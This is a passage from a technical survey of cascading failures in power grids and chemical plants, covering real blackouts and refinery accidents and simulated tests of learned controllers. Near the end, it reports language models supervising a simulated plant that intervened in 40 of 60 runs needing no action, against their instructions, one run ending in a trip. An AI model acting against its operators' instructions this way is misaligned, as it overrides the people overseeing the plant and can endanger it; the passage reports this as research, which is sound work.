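On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an area with about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It started in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had a software fault and overgrown trees. At 14:14, the program that raised alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stalled while processing an event, and the utility had no alarm for that kind of failure. When the server running the program failed at 14:41, everything on it, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08, but the alarms were still frozen, and the technicians didn't check with the operators that they worked.

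At 15:05, a high-voltage line touched a tree and disconnected while carrying only 44% of its rated flow. The grid no longer met the N-1 rule, and FirstEnergy's operators had 30 minutes to reduce the flows enough to meet it again, but they didn't know the line was out. A second line hit a tree 26 minutes later, at 88% of its rating, and a third at 15:41, at 93% of its emergency rating. The computers were still collecting mostly correct measurements and sending them to neighbouring utilities, some of which phoned to ask what was going on. The operators saw no alarms on their own screens, so they assumed until about 15:42 that the trouble was somewhere else.

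The power moved to smaller lines, and sixteen of those also failed. At 16:05:57, a zone 3 relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, the last high-voltage route into northern Ohio from the south-east. The line's flow was above its emergency rating and its voltage was low, but it had no short circuit. In less than five minutes, relays with similar settings disconnected another thirteen important lines. The Task Force concluded that the relays had not caused the blackout but had greatly expanded and accelerated it. If the relays had not disconnected them, the overloaded lines might have lasted between 15 minutes and an hour, perhaps long enough for someone to recognise the problem and cut off some customers.

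With the direct routes gone, power for Cleveland and Detroit flowed the long way round Lake Erie, from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario. This surge disconnected lines hundreds of kilometres from the trees in Ohio. It also caused large swings in voltage and frequency, which disconnected power stations. In the nearly five minutes after the Sammis-Star line failed, 29 generating units shut down. Another 50 shut down in the next seven seconds, and 431 more after that, when the north-east had separated from the rest of the grid and was breaking into islands. Most of New England kept its power because its generation roughly matched its consumption. To the south and west, denser networks with higher voltages absorbed the swings.

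Nearly all the automatic equipment on the lines operated as set. The exception was the alarm program, whose failure did most of its harm because people took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. The investigators estimated that shedding 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 2% of the 61,800 MW that the blackout affected, might have prevented the whole cascade if done before the Sammis-Star line failed. The area had no system to shed that demand automatically when voltage fell.

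### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 spread through rising voltage and left people almost no time to act. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was everything their mainland grids were supplying. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first blackout in continental Europe's connected grid in which generators disconnected in a cascade as voltage rose.

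In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which left the lines more lightly loaded. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces more reactive power than it uses, so these measures also raised the voltage. The voltage was still within limits at 12:32, when it started to climb quickly.

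Many wind and solar plants made the rise in voltage worse because they ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output regardless of the voltage. A plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power at full output, for example, absorbs only 10 at half output, even if the voltage is already too high. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in the minute after 12:32, which also reduced the reactive power they absorbed. Some conventional power stations, which were supposed to help control voltage, also absorbed less than they should have.

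At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, and plants across several provinces producing another 928 MW followed within the next two seconds. Each loss reduced the grid's capacity to absorb reactive power and pushed the voltage higher. By 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:21 relays opened the alternating-current lines to France.

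Spain could have absorbed more reactive power with the shunt reactors across its grid, large coils that lower the voltage when connected, but staff had to switch them by hand. Operators had disconnected some shortly before, when the swings made the voltage too low. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, which left little margin because some generators were allowed to disconnect above that voltage. Others disconnected earlier than the rules allowed.

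Load shedding started as designed but couldn't stop the collapse, because it responds to low frequency, which appeared only after the cascade of disconnections was well under way. Cutting off customers also leaves lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage, so load shedding can make this kind of failure worse.

The panel therefore wants more automation, including shunt reactors that switch automatically and plants that adjust their reactive power to the voltage. This is a reasonable response to a collapse that took about 90 seconds, but it would also give control software more to do. In the one-variable example of the previous section, a plant at a fixed power factor has k = 0 because it doesn't react to the voltage. Giving it a positive k should help, as long as the value still suits the grid after several lines disconnect.

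### The record on learned controllers

The two blackouts show how far a local fault can spread through a grid and how little time there may be to stop it. They are not evidence about machine learning. The Task Force blamed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, its operators' lack of awareness, its untrimmed trees and inadequate support from the regional coordinators. ENTSO-E's summary of root causes for the 2025 blackout includes voltage limits, plant settings and manual switching, but no learned controller.

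A learned controller could have contributed to an outage without routine records showing it. When three or more of Bonneville's lines failed together, the most common cause codes that Dobson and colleagues found included lightning, "unknown" (11%) and remedial action schemes (12%), which automatically disconnect equipment to protect the grid. A bad command from a learned policy might be recorded under either of the last two. Even the 472-page report on the Iberian blackout couldn't fully explain why another 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced their output or disconnected in the minute before the first large loss. Few grids let learned policies operate their equipment, so even a record with no such failures would be weak evidence that the policies are safe.

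## Learned grid controllers in simulation

Few learned policies operate real grids, so most evidence about how they fail comes from simulators. Researchers can run the same week of demand thousands of times with different controllers and record every collapse. How well the results apply to real grids depends on which of the processes described in the previous section the simulator includes.

### Grid2Op and its contests

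In 2019 the French grid operator RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests that continued until 2023. Entrants wrote agents to operate a simulated grid. From 2020 the contests used Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) describe the rules in their survey of the field, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*.

The simulation advances in five-minute steps. At each step the agent observes how the grid is connected, the flow on every line, the output of every generator and customer demand. It can then do nothing, open or close a line, rearrange the connections inside a substation, change what generators produce or, on some grids, use batteries. By default it can change only one substation and one line per step, and must wait before changing the same one again. A line that exceeds its limit for more than two steps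 in a row disconnects automatically and can't be reconnected for another ten. The run ends in failure as soon as the network splits or any customer or generator loses its connection.

Rearranging a substation is the least familiar of these actions. Each simulated substation has two busbars, the conductors that lines, generators and customers connect to, and normally everything connects to the same one. Moving some connections to the other busbar splits the substation in two, and power can no longer pass between the halves. Suppose lines A and B bring 300 MW from a power station to a substation, and lines C and D carry it on to a city. Each line has a limit of 180 MW. A and D have a reactance of 1, and B and C a reactance of 2, so A and D carry 200 MW each, a loading of 1.11, while B and C carry 100 MW each. If the agent puts A and C on one busbar and B and D on the other, it creates two separate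 routes, each with a reactance of 3. The routes share the power equally, so every line carries 150 MW, a loading of 0.83.

The split costs almost nothing, whereas the usual remedy for an overload is to pay power stations to change their output. But the split also removes a connection, so if line A fails, C becomes useless too and D has to carry all 300 MW. Without the split, C would have carried 100 MW of that.

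The contests generally grew harder, although the last one repeated the 2022 contest. The first used a grid with 14 substations. The next used one with 36 substations and about 65,000 possible switching actions, and later grids had up to 118 substations. In the summer of 2020 the organisers added an opponent, a second program that disconnects lines during the run. An agent that can keep the grid running despite these disconnections comes closer to meeting the N-1 rule, which Grid2Op doesn't otherwise enforce.

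Every entry that van der Sar and colleagues reviewed combined its learned or searched-for decisions with hand-written rules, so a learned agent's score partly reflects its rules. Typically, the agent does nothing until a line's loading passes a threshold, which averages 0.93. Many agents also reconnect lost lines as soon as they can and restore the original connections when the grid is safe. Some of the best entries involved no learning. In 2022 the second-placed team searched through possible switching actions by brute force, after reinforcement learning gave no better results. The third-placed team chose from 1,000 randomly selected combinations of line switching and generator changes.

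### How learned agents fail

Contest scores don't show what ended an agent's run. In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) studied what ended agents' runs on the 118-substation grid from the 2022 contest. They used 1,662 one-week scenarios based on the electricity mix expected in 2050, and ran three agents through each scenario ten times with different random events, for a total of 16,620 runs per agent.

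The passive agent never acts. The first learned agent changes a substation when any line's loading reaches 0.95. The second extends the first by also looking for a better overall topology, or pattern of connections, when the highest loading is between 0.85 and 0.95. For each failure, the researchers summarised the grid's state one step before the collapse, partly by comparing it with the start of the run. A clustering algorithm sorted these summaries into five groups, which the researchers named after their most distinctive features.

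| | Passive agent | First learned agent | Second learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 16,474 (99% of runs) | 11,695 (70%) | 11,466 (69%) |
| "Disconnected power lines" | 9,225 (56% of failures) | 1,360 (12%) | 1,424 (12%) |
| "Changed topology" | 1,573 (10%) | 7,191 (61%) | 6,676 (58%) |
| "Decreased load consumption" | 4,345 (26%) | 2,239 (19%) | 2,508 (22%) |
| Other two groups | 1,331 (8%) | 905 (8%) | 858 (7%) |

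The learned agents failed about 30% less often than the passive agent. Failures with many lines out of service fell by about 85%, but failures with a changed topology more than quadrupled.

The group labels don't show that the learned agents mostly bring down the grid by their own switching. The passive agent never switches anything, yet 1,573 of its failures were placed in the "changed topology" group. The algorithm grouped failures by overall resemblance, using 13 measures of loading, generation, demand and switching, and used no information about causes. An agent that rearranges substations will also tend to have some rearranged when the grid fails, whatever the reason for the failure. The median run in this group lasted 496 steps, or about 41 hours, longer than in any other group. In some of these runs, the agent may have prevented a loss of lines and so lasted long enough to meet a different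 problem.

The passive agent survived only 146 of its 16,620 runs. If all three agents faced the same runs, each learned agent lost at most 146 that would have lasted the week without it. In that case, at least 98% of the learned agents' failures came in runs that would have failed anyway, although the agents' switching may have made some of those runs fail sooner.

Some of the failures are weak evidence of any agent's skill. In 4,057 of the 39,635 failures, the opponent cut the same line, between substations 21 and 22. The customers beyond it then depended on one generator at substation 18. Every line along that route overloaded, and the grid collapsed in fewer than three steps, or under 15 minutes. Lehna and colleagues say this attack makes failure certain because the agents had no way to reduce demand, and they suggest that Grid2Op should let agents cut off some customers. Real operators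 can do that, and they would also be breaking the N-1 rule if they ran a grid that was sure to collapse after losing one line.

### When intervening is worse than doing nothing

Changing how often the same policy may act is a better test of whether switching causes collapses. Van der Sar and colleagues did this on the 14-substation grid with agents trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The clearest result comes from agents that had trained against an opponent and then ran the grid without one. They survived 81% of the steps on average when they could act only if a line's loading exceeded 0.99, but 10% when they could act from 0.8 upwards. An agent that did nothing survived 21%.

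The switching clearly did the damage here, since nothing else about the policy or the grid had changed. The agents had trained with the threshold at 0.99, so lowering it made them act in situations where they had never had to choose. The designers would have caused this distribution shift by adjusting one number that looks like a safety margin. Distribution shift can't be the whole explanation, though, because agents trained with the threshold at 0.8 survived only 4% of the steps at that threshold, and 25% when they had to wait until 0.99. These policies were poor to begin with, and acting more often gave them more chances to do harm.

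An operator might lower the threshold on a stressful day so that the agent acts earlier. With these agents, that precaution would have made a usable controller worse than no controller.

### With and without an opponent

The same survey directly tests what happens when lines start to fail. Each full run on the 14-substation grid lasts 8,064 steps, or four weeks. The "greedy" agent in the table, which doesn't learn, simulates every available action one step ahead and chooses the one that leaves the lowest maximum loading. The tuned agents combine the best settings from the researchers' earlier experiments, with one version for each condition.

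| Agent | Steps survived without an opponent | Steps survived with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| Greedy, no learning | 100% | 9.0% |
| PPO, trained without an opponent | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| PPO, trained with an opponent | 57.9% | 5.7% |
| PPO, tuned | 96.9% | 8.6% |

The tuned agent completed 94% of its runs without an opponent, but no agent completed a run with one, and even the greedy agent lasted only about two and a half days on average. Training against the opponent improved results slightly when the opponent was present but made them much worse when it was absent. Similarly, the one-variable controller in the previous sections was stable over a wider range but slower. The grid agents' training against the opponent also seems to have gone badly in itself, because their progress levelled off early and training five times as long didn't help.

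The opponent may be too strong. Van der Sar and colleagues cite other work in which disconnecting certain lines made this small network almost impossible to run, and they call for tests with a more balanced opponent. A survival rate of 9% is therefore a poor estimate of how an agent would cope with ordinary line faults. The comparison between agents is more informative, and the agent without learning came first in both columns.

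The argument for learned agents is that they decide faster. The greedy agent took about 370 milliseconds per decision to check some 130 actions, while the learned agents took about 2 milliseconds. At the same rate per action, checking all 65,000 actions on the 36-substation grid would take three minutes of every five-minute step, and each check would be slower on a larger grid. Entrants avoid this by shortening the list of actions in advance, but they risk dropping one they will later need.

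### Warnings and measures of robustness

An agent that sometimes fails would be safer if it could warn someone in time. In the 2021 contest, agents scored extra points for raising an alarm shortly before a collapse, and more if they identified the right part of the grid. A limited "attention budget" stopped them from raising alarms all the time.

Lehna and colleagues trained separate models to predict failures from the state of the grid. The best model correctly classified runs as about to fail or surviving in 87% of cases, and was equally accurate on a separate set of scenarios. It was weakest 25 minutes before a failure, when a warning would have been most useful. At that point it gave survival an average probability of 38%, partly because a single attack can cause a grid that looks healthy to fail.

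Half of the cases in the main dataset were survivals, a far smaller share than in normal operation. Suppose one in 100 heavily loaded moments leads to a failure, and the model correctly classifies 87% of failures and 87% of survivals. In 10,000 such moments, it would catch 87 of the 100 failures and raise 1,287 false alarms. Only about 6% of its warnings would be correct, and operators would soon learn to ignore them.

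Tjhay and colleagues propose finer measures than survival. They distinguish robustness, which is keeping up performance under disturbance, from resilience, which is recovering afterwards. For robustness, they take the difference between the agent's total reward with and without the disturbance. They also count the decisions that changed and measure how much each differs from the original. Another measure divides the total reward by the number of steps in which the agent acted. If two agents each earn 1,000 points, one acting in 20 steps and the other in 200, they score 50 and 5. Their total rewards are equal, although the second agent is wearing out switches and using up its margin for error.

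The resilience metrics are how long performance keeps falling, how low it gets and how long it takes to recover. On a 14-substation grid, corrupted inputs typically made the controller's reward decline for about a day and a half of simulated time, and recovery took about as long. A controller that recovers by itself may therefore still leave the grid weakened through a whole evening peak, when an unrelated line failure would do more harm than usual.

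These measures don't yet have thresholds for certifying an agent. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but doesn't specify in detail how to measure robustness, and Tjhay and colleagues leave setting the thresholds to future work.

### Controllers built to prevent or stop cascades

Learned controllers could also make cascades rarer, which is the aim of most of this research. One approach is to plan several moves ahead, as a chess program does. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, to the 14-substation grid. A similar program had won the 2022 contest. When the highest line loading passes 0.98, the program simulates up to 250 continuations, favouring moves that have gone well so far but also trying ones it has rarely tried. It then uses the move whose branch keeps the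 grid running longest as a training example for a neural network, which can guide later searches.

The best version survived 98.4% of the steps, compared with 91.8% for a tuned PPO agent and 10.5% for doing nothing. Its reward was 1 for every step in which the grid was still running and 0 otherwise. More elaborate rewards, which also counted energy losses or distance from the original layout, did worse. Zetto and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on these rewards may reject a move that briefly raises a line's loading, even when the move is the only way to survive. Extra goals can mislead a policy if they compete with the one that matters, although the more common worry is that a reward leaves something out.

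Search without the neural network worked nearly as well as the guided versions and needed less training. Zetto and colleagues conclude that the search and the hand-written rules may contribute more to performance than the learned policy does, which fits the greedy agent's success in the survey. Relying on search also shifts risk to the model in which the planner tests its actions, because errors in that model can lead to bad choices. In Grid2Op, the model closely matches the grid being controlled. A real grid's model can be wrong, as in 2003, when FirstEnergy's operators didn't know that a line was out.

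Other controllers act after a cascade has begun. *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (Sami, Biswas and Naeini, 2026) starts each simulation with two random line failures. The program recalculates the flows with the linear power-flow equation, and the agent may then open a line or do nothing. If any lines are overloaded, the most overloaded one disconnects, and the process repeats until no more lines fail. Opening a working line can help, as splitting a substation can, because it forces power away from the line that is about to fail.

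Sami and colleagues trained six agents on 400 cascades for each of three standard test grids and tested them on another 100. The best agent used a graph neural network, which lets each line's data influence the calculation for neighbouring lines. It reduced the average number of lost lines by 16% on the 39-node grid, 21% on the 57-node grid and 15% on the 118-node grid. Unserved demand fell by 28%, 25% and 5% respectively.

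With the other five agents, the largest grid lost more lines on average than it did without control. This count includes lines the agents opened deliberately, so it could exaggerate the harm, but three of the five also left 4 to 7% more demand unserved. All six agents had the same reward and training cascades, and differed only in their learning algorithm and network design. A utility that tested them only on the two smaller grids could have chosen one that makes cascades worse on the largest, because on the smaller grids all six reduced both averages or came within 1% of the result without control.

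The simulated cascades are also much more severe than recorded ones. Without control, the 118-node grid lost at least 97 of its 186 lines in every test. In the 14 years of utility records that Dobson and colleagues studied, 84% of cascades stopped after the first round. A controller that trains only on severe cascades gets little practice at recognising one that would stop by itself. The simulation also doesn't model the time between outages, so the agent can act after every outage, however quickly the next one would follow. In August 2003, thirteen important lines disconnected in less than five minutes. Other learned controllers choose lines with an influence graph, a map of which outages tend to follow which.

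Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances*, work on the scale of seconds. Admittance measures how easily a line carries alternating current, and some lines have devices that can adjust it. The simulation follows the angle θ_i at each node with the swing equation:

m_i·θ_i″ + γ_i·θ_i′ = P_i − Σ_j K_ij·sin(θ_i − θ_j)

θ_i′ is the speed of the angle relative to the grid's normal frequency, θ_i″ is the rate at which that speed changes, m_i is the inertia of the rotating machines, γ_i is the damping and P_i is the power entering at the node. K_ij is the strength of the line between nodes i and j, which the controller changes through the admittance. In a steady state, the left side is zero. If the angles are also small, the sine is nearly equal to the angle, and the equation reduces to the linear one in the previous section,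 with K_ij in place of 1/X_ij. The left side describes how the grid moves from one steady state to the next, during which generators can fall out of step.

Park and colleagues tested a learned controller on a simplified British grid with 54 nodes. It reduced frequency fluctuations, measured as a variance, by 53% on average over the ten seconds after a line fault, which made the typical swing roughly 31% smaller. It left most minor faults alone and made one slightly worse. Adjustable devices, which cost about $20 million each, achieved most of the benefit when placed on only five lines. The controller was tested on the same 105 faults it had trained on, so the results don't show how it would handle unfamiliar ones. Park and colleagues suggest that the method could also limit cascades, but they have not tested this, because each simulation contained a single fault and kept all voltages constant.

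### The distance to a control room

All these results come from simulations, including those that involved grid operators. Staff of 50Hertz in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands contributed to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025). The method produces several policies that give different weights to low line loadings, few switching actions and staying close to the original layout, so operators could choose the balance they prefer. When an opponent disconnected lines, these policies were 30% more successful at preventing failure than a policy trained on line loading alone. However, the grid had only five substations, and the final tests used just two scenarios.

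Such an agent will most likely be used first as an adviser. Tjhay and colleagues envisage a human dispatcher who receives a recommended action with its predicted effect and the agent's confidence, and can accept it, ask for an explanation or look for an alternative. A person has time to do this when decisions come every five minutes, but an agent that controls line admittances within seconds of a fault would have to act alone. Park and colleagues have not yet fully tested theirs with existing dispatch systems or on a full-scale grid.

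Grid2Op's five-minute steps are also too long to capture the fastest failures. The collapse in Spain and Portugal took about 90 seconds, so it could have begun and ended between two of an agent's decisions. The simulator disconnects lines that have been overloaded for too long, whereas the relays that accelerated the 2003 blackout responded to low voltage combined with high current. Grid2Op also omits neighbouring control rooms and the telephone, gas and water systems that might fail along with the grid.

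A standard Grid2Op run also cannot measure how far a failure spreads, because it stops when the first customer or generator is cut off. A blackout in one village therefore counts the same as a national one. Survival times indicate how soon a controller's grid first fails. To measure the size of the resulting blackout, researchers need simulations that continue until the cascade stops. The simulations by Sami and colleagues do this, but they leave out voltage and time.

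The contests also leave voltage control and the balance between generation and demand to the simulator, so an agent can learn behavior whose harmful effects never appear in training. Many of these agents reconnect every lost line as soon as possible, and their rewards are typically based on line loadings, energy losses or survival. On 28 April 2025, reconnecting lines was one of the steps that raised the voltage in Spain before the collapse. Training in Grid2Op would not have discouraged an agent from taking that step.

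## Industrial plants: how an upset passes from one unit to the next

An upset in a chemical plant or refinery usually spreads more slowly than one in a power grid, because it travels as liquid, gas or heat through pipes and tanks. Operators may have hours to respond, but they may also take hours to notice the upset, since the first visible sign can appear several units away from the valve that caused it.

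### Couplings inside a plant

A unit is a piece of equipment with one main job, such as a reactor, a distillation column or a compressor. Most units feed another, so a change in the flow, temperature or composition of one unit's output disturbs the next. Units also exchange heat. To save fuel, engineers use a hot stream that needs cooling to warm a cold stream that needs heating. If the hot stream runs cooler than usual, so does the stream it warms. Recycle streams carry unreacted material from the end of the process back to the start. Even units with no pipe between them may share steam, electricity, cooling water or fuel gas.

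A fault in a shared supply can affect a whole site at once. In July 1994, lightning cut the power at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, for 0.4 seconds. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, this loss and later power dips repeatedly stopped pumps and coolers, which led the safety valves on the crude oil column to open. Another lightning strike set fire to the escaping vapour.

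### Following one wrong valve setting

Suppose a plant turns substance A into product B. The reactor converts only part of the A, and the mixture flows to a distillation column, which separates the two because A boils at a lower temperature. At the bottom of the column, a heat exchanger called the reboiler uses steam to boil the liquid. Unreacted A leaves the top as vapour, condenses and flows through a buffer tank back to the reactor, while B leaves at the bottom.

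If a controller opens the steam valve too far, the reboiler boils too much liquid, the level at the bottom of the column falls, and some of the B goes out of the top with the A. The product at the bottom is as pure as before, so testing it doesn't reveal the problem. The extra steam use lowers the pressure in the shared steam pipes, and other columns get less heat until the boilers catch up.

The buffer tank delays what happens next. Say it holds 60 cubic metres and 20 flow through it each hour. If the contents mix well, the composition at the outlet completes a fraction

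1 − e^(−t/3)

of the change at the inlet after t hours, where 3 is the tank's volume divided by the hourly flow. If someone corrects the valve after one hour, the change at the outlet peaks at 28% of the change at the inlet. If nobody does, it reaches 63% after three hours and 95% after nine. The tank therefore protects the reactor well against a short error, but only postpones the effects of a lasting one. It also has a limited capacity for extra liquid. With 30 cubic metres of free space and 5 more coming in each hour than going out, it is full in six hours.

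The unwanted B then reaches the reactor and displaces some of the A. Less A reacts, and if the reaction gives off heat, the reactor cools. If the reactor's hot output also warms its feed, the feed gets colder too, which slows the reaction further.

Recycling then sends the problem round again. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the reactor still makes 10 tonnes of B an hour and the column sends a fraction f of the B it receives back to the reactor. The amount of B entering the column, F, settles where

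F = 10 + f·F, so F = 10/(1 − f)

The column receives 10.2 tonnes of B an hour when f is 0.02, 12.5 tonnes when f is 0.2, and 20 tonnes when f is 0.5. This is the same sum as for line outages in a power grid, with f in place of λ. The extra flow may also make the column separate less well, which raises f again. An operator who has already corrected the steam valve may see a second disturbance hours later and mistake it for a new fault.

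### The layers behind the controller

Most automatic valves in a plant follow simple feedback rules known as PID control, which respond to the current deviation from a target, its accumulated total and its rate of change. At a higher level, advanced process control may use a model of the plant to choose those targets, called setpoints. A learned controller can work at either level. If it lets a pressure or level drift too far, an alarm calls an operator. If the operator doesn't fix the problem, an independent safety instrumented system stops pumps and closes valves. The last layer is often a relief valve, which opens mechanically at a fixed pressure and typically sends the contents to a flare, where they burn.

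The failure probabilities of several layers of protection can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a controller lets the pressure in a vessel rise dangerously once a year, operators miss one alarm in 10, and the shutdown system and the relief valve each fail one time in 100. If these failures are independent, all the layers would fail together once in 100,000 years. But if the alarm and the shutdown system read the same pressure gauge, and it sticks one time in 20, all the layers would fail together about once in 2,000 years.

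A shutdown that protects one unit cuts off the feed to the units downstream and leaves those upstream with nowhere to send their output. *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* describes an extreme case, in which losing a coolant pump can force a submarine's reactor to shut down. The shutdown is safe for the reactor but creates safety problems for the submarine as a whole. The paper's alternative is a learned controller that keeps the reactor running in a reduced mode, with the coolant circulating naturally.

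Protective actions also played a part in the fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022. BIC Magazine reported in *bp's Toledo refinery hit by multiple problems, leak before fire* that a relief valve opened and began to vibrate, and that vibration in the piping caused a leak of 63,625 pounds (29 tonnes) of naphtha, a flammable liquid. Workers stabilised the situation by shutting down and bypassing several units, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. Later that day, a worker stopped a leaking crude oil pump, and another pump sped up to maintain the flow.

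That evening, naphtha overflowed from a drum that normally held only gas. The drum supplied fuel gas to boilers and furnaces around the refinery, and the naphtha reached them through the same pipes, as the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) explained in *Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Refinery* (2023). Two employees released naphtha to the ground, where it formed a vapour cloud and caught fire. Two people died. In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*, the CSB counted 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the incident, about five a minute. Alarms at that rate added to the operators' delays and errors.

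### A stuck valve at Milford Haven

No known accident investigation attributes a cascade in an industrial plant to a learned controller. As with power grids, this is weak evidence of safety, because the process industries have so far made only limited use of reinforcement learning (*From Detection to Action*, 2026). Conventional control faults do spread between units, however, as in the well-documented case that began with the storm at Milford Haven.

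By the end of the morning, operators had shut down all the cracking company's units except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. In that unit, a low liquid level had caused several valves to close. When the level recovered, one valve stayed shut, although it appeared open in the control room, according to *Explosion et incendies*, a summary by the Belgian government's Direction risques chimiques. The Institution of Chemical Engineers identifies this valve as the level control valve of the debutaniser, a distillation column that removes butane and lighter gases.

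Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes the rest of the chain in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Pumps kept pushing liquid into a vessel whose outlet was closed. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare. A drum along the way was meant to catch liquid, but it couldn't hold this much. Liquid entered the drum's outlet pipe, which failed at a corroded bend and released 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. They exploded about five hours after the plant disturbances began. The relief system had spread the problem from an overfull vessel to the flare, which also served other equipment. With the flare out of action, the safest course was to let the fires burn, and they lasted more than two days. Nobody died, but the refinery was shut for nine weeks.

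A learned controller that received the same false valve position could have made the same mistake. Comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out might have exposed the fault, but the operators' screens gave no such overview and there were too many alarms. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A policy whose reward counts production but not the risk of overfilling would also be biased towards keeping the unit running.

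### Faults in a simulated plant

Researchers can study such failures safely on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant from 1993. *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (2023) lists its five main units: a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a recycle compressor and a stripper, which is a column that purifies the product. The simulation provides 41 measurements and 12 controls, and the plant becomes unstable without a controller.

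In *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023) tested a policy on a fault slightly worse than the one it was trained on. The policy controlled the valve for one of the plant's feeds. It was trained on a fault that cut this feed by 65% and tested on a cut of 70%. The score is minus the total deviation from the target flow, so values closer to zero are better.

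| Controller | 65% loss (as in training) | 70% loss (new) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | −17.71 | −23.54 |
| Learned | −2.58 | −12.25 |
| Learned plus PID | −1.85 | −6.25 |

The learned controller reacted faster than PID and scored better in both conditions. But with the larger fault, its total deviation grew almost fivefold, while PID's grew by a third, and it couldn't bring the flow back to normal. The combined controller adds the two outputs. In the familiar fault, the PID output faded to zero once the learned controller had taken over. In the larger fault, the PID output came back and supplied part of the correction that the learned controller didn't.

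Giving a learned controller more measurements didn't automatically help. Abbas and colleagues gave a standard reinforcement-learning agent all 41 measurements and tested it on the 65% fault, in a longer test with a different scoring scale. It scored about −20,700, worse than PID's score of about −14,900. The best combined controller scored about −14,300 by using its learned part only when it detected an abnormal state. These tests measured how well one valve was controlled and didn't trace the effects through the other units.

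In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) put language models in charge of the whole plant. These are learned controllers, although nobody had trained them on this plant. They could change setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops, run approved procedures, do nothing or order a shutdown, but they couldn't move valves directly. Before each action took effect, software checked it against fixed limits and usually also simulated the next six hours with and without it.

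Each model setup ran 13 scenarios three times, for 39 runs of 48 simulated hours each. In 15 of these runs, basic control could handle the situation and the right choice was to do nothing. A trip is an automatic emergency shutdown.

| Supervision | Trips in 39 runs | Unneeded interventions in 15 runs | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control only | 15 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | 1,123 |
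| Hand-written alarm rules | 0 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 1,058 |

The models prevented nearly all the trips that occurred under basic control, including those that began in the recycle loop. In one scenario, the ratio of two feed gases changed at hour two and material built up in the loop. Under basic control, the reactor reached its pressure limit at about hour six. Full conventional control did at least as well at preventing trips and produced more, but engineers had tuned it for this plant.

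All three trips under model control occurred at the stripper, far from where the trouble started. In one run, the feed composition varied at random, which basic control would have handled. GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault and took five actions between hours 4 and 9.6, each of which passed its six-hour check. Together, the actions caused large swings in the levels of the connected vessels, and the stripper drained to its limit at hour 16.5, almost seven hours after the last action.

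This is the buffer problem from the steam valve example. A vessel can absorb the effect of one action for longer than the check lasts, but the effects of several actions add up. Alhazmi recommends checking sequences of actions, and blocking any intervention when the forecast without it is satisfactory. The models had instructions to leave self-correcting disturbances alone and a six-hour forecast without intervention, but they still intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that didn't need it. Forecasting would be harder in a real plant, because these forecasts started from the simulated plant's exact state and included the fault in progress.

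The checks contributed little to the best results. When Alhazmi removed them from Claude Sonnet-5 at high effort, it still completed all 39 runs. The information the models received mattered more. In a scenario that called for a new product mix, this model took no action and left the composition 13.6 percentage points off target. After Alhazmi added the gap between target and actual composition to the plant summary given to the model, the error fell to 0.2 points.

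### Approving a controller before use

A plant's owner needs to know in advance which policies are safe enough to install. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, developed a test for this and tried it on the Tennessee Eastman process and a simulated paper mill. They give a policy a score in each simulated condition:

score = 1 − (0.5·v + 0.3·c + 0.2·r)

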